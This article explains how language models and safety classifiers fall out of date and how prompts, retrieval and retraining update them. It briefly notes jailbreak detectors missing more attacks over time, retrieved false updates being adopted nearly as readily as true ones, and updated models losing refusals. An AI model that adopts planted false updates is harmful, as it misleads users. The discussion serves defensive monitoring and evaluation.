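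Random samples are a poor way to find rare harms. If one request in 1,000 is harmful, a sample of 1,000 will contain about one, which isn't enough to measure how many the classifier misses. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pinterest handles this. It samples risky and widely viewed posts more often, then corrects for this by weighting each sampled post, so that one with a 1 in 100 chance of selection counts as 100 posts. Every post has some chance of selection, so the sample can include violations that the existing filters miss.

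Pinterest uses a language model to label the sample every day and regularly compares the model's labels with human ones. Wrongly flagged posts can push the estimate up when real violations are rare, so the company treats a sudden rise as suspect until people have checked the posts that contribute most to it.

Labels are also necessary for detecting concept shift. Prinster and colleagues give the example of a system that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. A new strain appears that is especially severe in children. The patients look the same as before, so a test on the inputs alone does not detect the change, which shows up only in their diagnoses.

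Dated test sets show how quickly a classifier's errors grow, and so how often a company should collect new labels. Piet and colleagues point out that most collections of jailbreaks have no dates. In their dated collection, the rise in missed jailbreaks from 0.2% to 5.5% would have lowered the share of prompts flagged by only about 0.9 percentage points if jailbreaks had stayed equally common. A change that small could easily fail to trigger an alarm based only on the share flagged, even though the detector was missing more than 25 times as many jailbreaks.

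## What prompting, retrieval and retraining can update

A company whose model is out of date can put today's date in the prompt, add current documents, or train the model further. A date or document affects only answers written with it in the prompt, while training affects every later answer because it changes the model's weights.

Yamamoto and Kawahara (2026), in *Style-Debiased DPO*, split a model's chance of answering a factual question correctly into two parts:

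P(correct) = P(stored) × P(given | stored)

Suppose a test covers recent changes, and a model has stored 60% of them but gives the new answer for only half of those, so it gets 30% right (these figures are invented). A perfect cue in the prompt could raise its score to 60%. Scoring higher would require new information, either in the prompt or in the weights.

| Remedy | What it changes |
|---|---|
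| Date in the prompt | The year the model states, and which stored fact it favours |
| Retrieved document | The information available for one answer |
| Training on selected facts | Those facts, and often unrelated ones too |
| Training on recent text in general | Many facts and word frequencies at once |

### What a date can select

Adding a date to the prompt can bring out a newer fact that the model has stored, because it makes the answer for that year more likely. A date prefix did this in 61% to 81% of the conflicts that Hossain and colleagues identified, but in all of those the model could already produce the newer name.

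If an office changed hands after the training data ended, nothing in that data identifies the new holder. Including a later date in the prompt can then, at best, lower the model's confidence in the old name. That would still be useful, because the model could answer "I don't know".

Putting a date in the prompt doesn't reliably change what a model treats as the present. One model that van Adrichem and colleagues tested stated the year from its prompt in 94.6% of cases but used matching verb tenses in only 1.7%. As with single facts, a date can get a model to give a newer base rate only if the model learned how that rate changed. Even with the year in the prompt, GPT-5.4 typically captured about a quarter of the largest shifts in public opinion.

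### Current documents and stored associations

Retrieval can supply a missing fact. A search system finds relevant documents and puts them in the prompt, where the model can copy the new answer. But the old answer is still in the weights, and both answers influence the next word.

Attention heads copy information from earlier tokens, and feed-forward layers add much of what the model learned in training. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) describes earlier research that found two reasons why a document may have too little effect. Attention heads can fail to carry the document's content to the answer, and feed-forward layers can overwrite that content with a stored fact.

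As a simplified example, suppose the document adds 4 to the new name's score and the weights add 3 to the old name's. The new name then gets 1/(1 + e⁻¹), or 73%, of the probability that the two names share. If the document added only 2, the new name would get 27%.

Adjusting a single attention head is not a reliable fix. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) cites research in which heads switched between favouring the document and favouring memory when the degree of conflict between the two changed slightly.

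Models usually follow a single clear document. In *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, four of five models did so at least 94% of the time. This fits the earlier results on software libraries, where few of the failures came from models going back to the old function.

Retrieval is less reliable when the prompt also contains the old answer. Guo, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *When Context Changes*, gave models logs of 2,048 operations in a warehouse or a software build and asked about the current state, such as which parcel is now in a given slot. GPT-5.6 Sol answered 9 of 40 questions correctly. Claude Opus 4.8 answered 18 correctly, and nine of its failures came from reaching the output length limit. Both models got all 40 right when the prompt contained the final state instead of the history.

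That task requires following parcels through many moves, so the errors don't come purely from a preference for old answers. In a simpler test, the prompt contained 256 old values of an item and its current value. GPT-4o gave an old value on 32 of 36 prompts, while GPT-5 and Gemini made no errors. Both tests put the old value in the prompt, so they don't show how often a fact in the weights overrides a correct document.

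Guo and colleagues trace many of the errors to attention. In their simplified mathematical model, the chance of copying a value equals its share of the attention. If the current value gets twice as much attention as each of four old ones, its share is 2/6, so the answer is out of date two-thirds of the time. When Qwen2.5-7B answered wrongly, its activations still contained information about the current value, and a simple classifier using them gave that value an average probability of 84.8%. Redirecting attention towards the current value corrected most of these errors when the question asked for the value directly.

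A search system could avoid much of the problem by leaving out superseded documents, but it would have to identify them first. Relying on the model to compare dates works only partly. *EvolveBench* (Zhu, Liao and colleagues, 2025) asked models about one period and gave them a passage about another. When the question was about the past and the passage was about the present, five models' scores fell by an average of 47.66%. When the question was about the present and the passage was outdated, scores fell by 18.17%, perhaps because the models were less accurate about the present to begin with, so their scores had less room to fall.

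In the first of these tests, GPT-4o repeated the passage's answer 14.6% of the time when the passage included dates and 39.6% when it didn't. Qwen2.5-72B repeated it 64.2% of the time even with dates.

Retrieval also gives outsiders a way to change a model's answers. *What It Costs to Compose, Rebuild, and Correct Precomputed Memory* (2026) found that when an update named the question, a model adopted false updates nearly as readily as true ones.

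### Teaching facts one after another

Some methods rewrite single facts directly in the weights. The best known, ROME and MEMIT, usually make a model give the new answer. But Yamamoto and Kawahara cite a 2024 study in which the edited models could answer only about 2% of questions about the old fact in the period when it was true. For example, a model edited to name the new president would usually be unable to say who held the office before.

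Ordinary training on a new fact can also damage a model's knowledge of unrelated facts. In *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?* (July 2026), O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues taught a small model, Qwen3-4B, twenty invented facts in sequence. One was that "Zorvathine" is a metal that melts when cooled below −10 °C. One version of the training repeated each fact in two fixed formats, while the other used 24 varied examples, including paraphrases, questions with answers, and consequences of the fact.

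After the twentieth fact, the model taught with repeated statements answered 1% of questions about the first nineteen correctly. The model taught with varied examples answered 46%. To find out why, the researchers taught one original fact followed by ten others, and varied the method for each:

| Method for the original fact | Original fact retained after ten repeated-statement facts | Retained after ten varied-example facts |
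|---|---|---|
| Repeated statements | 9.0% | 47.8% |
| Varied examples | 7.8% | 44.2% |

The result depended on how the model learned the later facts, and almost not at all on how it learned the original one. This may be partly because repeating one sentence changes the weights more than training for the same number of steps on varied examples, a difference the researchers didn't control for.

Some facts taught with repeated statements ended up with no correct answers. For these facts, the model's log-probability for the original statement still kept a median of 69% of its increase from training. Just over two-thirds of the wrong answers contained something from a fact taught later. This resembles the conflict between old and new office-holders, but here the newer fact displaces the older one and the two are unrelated.

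Even with varied examples, retraining lowered the model's score on 100 general questions, mostly mathematics and school subjects, from 81.0% to 62.3%. With so few facts to update, putting the relevant one in the prompt is safer. The original model answered 91% of questions correctly this way, though the marking was more lenient than for the 46% result.

### Keeping old facts tied to their periods

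Training can preserve an old fact if it teaches when the fact was true. Yamamoto and Kawahara tried this in September 2026 with 8,819 changes, each with an old fact, a new fact and their dates. They first trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on paraphrases of all these facts and questions about them.

They then used direct preference optimization (DPO), which raises the probability of a preferred answer and lowers that of a rejected one. The preferred answer was the reference answer, and the rejected one was the model's own. But in 85.2% of the pairs, the model's answer was correct and differed from the reference only in style, so plain DPO mostly trained the model away from correct answers.

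Their method, style-debiased DPO, has a second language model find these pairs and reverses them, so that the model's own correct answer becomes the preferred one. If p is the share of pairs with a real factual difference, each reversed pair gets the weight

w = p / (1 − p)

Here p is 0.148, so w is about 0.174. In 1,000 pairs, the 148 ordinary ones favour the reference style and have a total weight of 148. The other 852 favour the model's style and have a total weight of 852 × 0.174, which is also about 148. The effects of style therefore cancel at the start of training if the difference in style is about the same in every pair.

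| Training | New facts correct | Old facts correct |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrases and questions only | 89.2% | 87.8% |
| Plus plain DPO | 62.0% | 85.5% |
| Plus style-debiased DPO | 98.7% | 97.6% |

These results show that a model can keep both old and new facts and choose between them by period. The training material covered both, so it's unclear whether the model would retain old facts missing from the update. The results also come from a single run. To use this method, a company would need a list of every changed fact with its dates, which is easier to compile for presidents than for social habits.

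### Training on recent text in general

Continued pretraining, which trains an existing model on newer text, doesn't require such a list. Öncel, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs*, trained six open models on 6 billion tokens of educational web pages collected after their cutoffs. Five of the six did better on later news. Average scores on 13 general benchmarks stayed within one percentage point of the original models' scores.

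Five models also improved on news from before their cutoffs, probably because they were partly retraining on old material. Between 60% and 70% of the web addresses in the new collections had appeared in earlier ones. This overlap may also explain why the models retained earlier knowledge so much better than the one that learned twenty invented facts.

The averages hide many individual losses. On true-or-false questions about news after its cutoff, OLMo-2 7B changed 25.3% of its answers from wrong to right and 13.1% from right to wrong. Across all the training runs, models lost about 0.6 correct answers for each one they gained. Some of these changes must be luck, since a model that is guessing on a true-or-false question can easily change its answer.

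Repeated updates make forgetting worse unless training includes old text. In *TiC-LM*, Li, Armandpour and colleagues (2025) updated models month by month on web pages from May 2013 to July 2024. Models trained only on each month's new text forgot much of the older material. Using older text for half of each month's training, with a gradually falling learning rate, nearly matched retraining from scratch every two years and required 2.6 times less computation.

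Replaying too much old text during retraining is also a problem. If every month's text gets an equal share of the training, the newest month makes up less than 1% by the 114th month. Replaying old text also made the models worse on fast-changing subjects such as the PyTorch library, though it helped with NumPy, which is more stable.

### Time stamps and time vectors

An earlier approach labelled the training text with its date. Dhingra, Cole and colleagues (2021), in *Time-Aware Language Models as Temporal Knowledge Bases*, put a prefix such as "year: 2014" before each passage of news. "Cristiano Ronaldo plays for Real Madrid" and "Cristiano Ronaldo plays for Juventus" can then both be true, each for its own year, instead of contradicting each other.

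The gains were modest. The score on changeable facts from 2010 to 2018, the years the training covered, rose from 28.1 to 29.6 out of 100, and the score on facts from the next two years rose from 19.8 to 22.2. The larger benefit was in updating, because a dated model could learn new text without losing older facts, in one-thirtieth of the steps that retraining took.

Later work built time into the model's structure or the order of its training. Faro, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *TiMoE*, trained separate models on two-year slices of text and combined their predictions, leaving out any model whose slice ended after the date of the question. This reduced errors from using later knowledge by up to 15%. Malamud, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models*, trained models only on text available by each date. Such models usually perform well below ordinary ones, but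 the gap narrowed as the models got larger.

Fabre, Pilchen and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Data Temporality Impact on Large Language Models Pre-training*, trained a model with 6 billion parameters on web pages in date order. It matched a model trained on shuffled pages on general tests, and its factual knowledge was more up to date. The model trained on shuffled pages did best on facts from older years, possibly because those facts were repeated more often. The comparison isn't exact, since the ordered pages ran from 2018 to 2025 and the shuffled ones from 2020 to 2024.

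Training a model on data in date order can also make later updates faster. *Specialists Learn Faster* (Zhao and Zhu, 2026) reports that models trained on invented biographies in date order needed 27% to 58% fewer steps to learn a new fact, but mostly forgot earlier years. Shuffling the older records and ordering only the recent ones preserved the history and still cut the steps by 16% to 44%.

Time vectors work on the weights after training. Nylund, Gururangan and Smith (2023), in *Time is Encoded in the Weights of Finetuned Language Models*, fine-tuned a model on text from one period t and subtracted the original weights:

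τ(t) = θ(t) − θ(original)

Adding the average of two such vectors to the original model improves its performance on text from the years in between. On a test of identifying political affiliation, models fine-tuned on text from 2015 or 2020 scored about 0.69 and 0.70 on the intervening years. The model with the averaged vector scored 0.78, and models fine-tuned on text from the year being tested scored 0.83.

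Updating a model to a later year is harder. The researchers added the difference between vectors made from unlabelled text of the two years, so they still needed text from the target year. They also tried 324 combinations of weights and reported the best, so a company could not count on gains as large as those reported.

Follow-up studies also had difficulty extrapolating to future years. *TARDIS* (2025) applied the idea to activations instead of weights and found that extending a trend beyond the known years occasionally failed badly. *Scaling Up Temporal Domain Generalization via Temporal Experts Averaging* (2025) averaged models from past periods instead of trying to predict future weights precisely, and gave more influence to the models likely to be closest to those weights. *Temporal Preference Optimization for Unsupervised Retrieval* (2026) applied the method to the retriever. A retriever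 extended to 2023 from earlier years scored 30.0 on a ranking test, compared with 42.5 for one trained on documents from 2023.

### Why correct facts can leave base rates wrong

Correcting thousands of facts may hardly change a model's estimate of how common something is. Suppose a corpus describes 100,000 new cars, 10% of them electric, and the true share has since risen to 20%. If developers add accurate descriptions of 5,000 recent sales, 20% of them electric, the electric share in the corpus rises only to 11,000 out of 105,000, or about 10.5%.

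If the developers choose newsworthy facts instead, all 5,000 cars might be electric, and the share would rise to 14.3%. With 15,000 electric cars it would reach 21.7%, which is too high even though every added sentence is true. Models don't simply count, and recent training may have more influence than older text. But there is no reason to expect the errors to cancel.

Developers could train the model on the new percentage itself, which should correct its answer to a direct question but perhaps not its estimates for particular groups or the characters in its stories. In O'Neill and colleagues' experiments, models trained on repeated statements of a fact could often state it but not use it. They scored 26 to 28 points lower when they had to apply the fact correctly than when they only had to mention it. For models trained on varied examples, the gap was only 3 to 4 points.

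Nobody seems to have tested this directly by updating many individual facts in a model and then comparing its base rates with a new survey. Plečko and colleagues came close when they tried to teach health statistics through biographies, which brought little improvement.

*A Systematic Analysis on the Temporal Generalization of Language Models* (2024) offers indirect evidence, from social media classifiers, that newer pretraining text is not enough to keep a model current. Recent labelled examples improved topic classification by 2.0% in models whose pretraining text covered the test period and by 0.6% in the others. If newer pretraining text were enough, the first group should have gained less from these examples.

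The simplest way to update a published base rate is to put the current figure in the prompt. Web access alone is less dependable, since it didn't raise GPT-4.1's scores on population questions. Developers can update a safety classifier separately from the main model. They can correct its scores for a new base rate or, while attacks change slowly, retrain it on labels it has produced itself.

### Safety tests after an update

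Adding a new date or document takes little work, though it lengthens the prompt for every request. Continued pretraining takes more work than the computing time suggests. Öncel and colleagues recommend doing it before post-training, so a company would have to repeat the post-training, including any safety training, after each update. The same post-training can also affect models differently. After the update, a DPO stage improved OLMo-2 7B's answers about the news but slightly worsened those of Llama-3.1-8B.

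Safety results from before the update therefore describe a different model. The general benchmarks in these training studies can't replace new safety tests, because they measure skills like mathematics and common sense, not refusal of harmful requests. The updated model could keep its average score and still stop refusing some of those requests, just as it lost individual facts. Any safety classifier that uses the model's activations also needs its threshold rechecked.

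Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) can limit the risk by training a small set of extra weights and leaving the original ones unchanged. In Öncel and colleagues' tests on two models, the models learned about as much news with LoRA as with full training. If the company keeps the extra weights separate, it can remove the update when the model fails a safety test.
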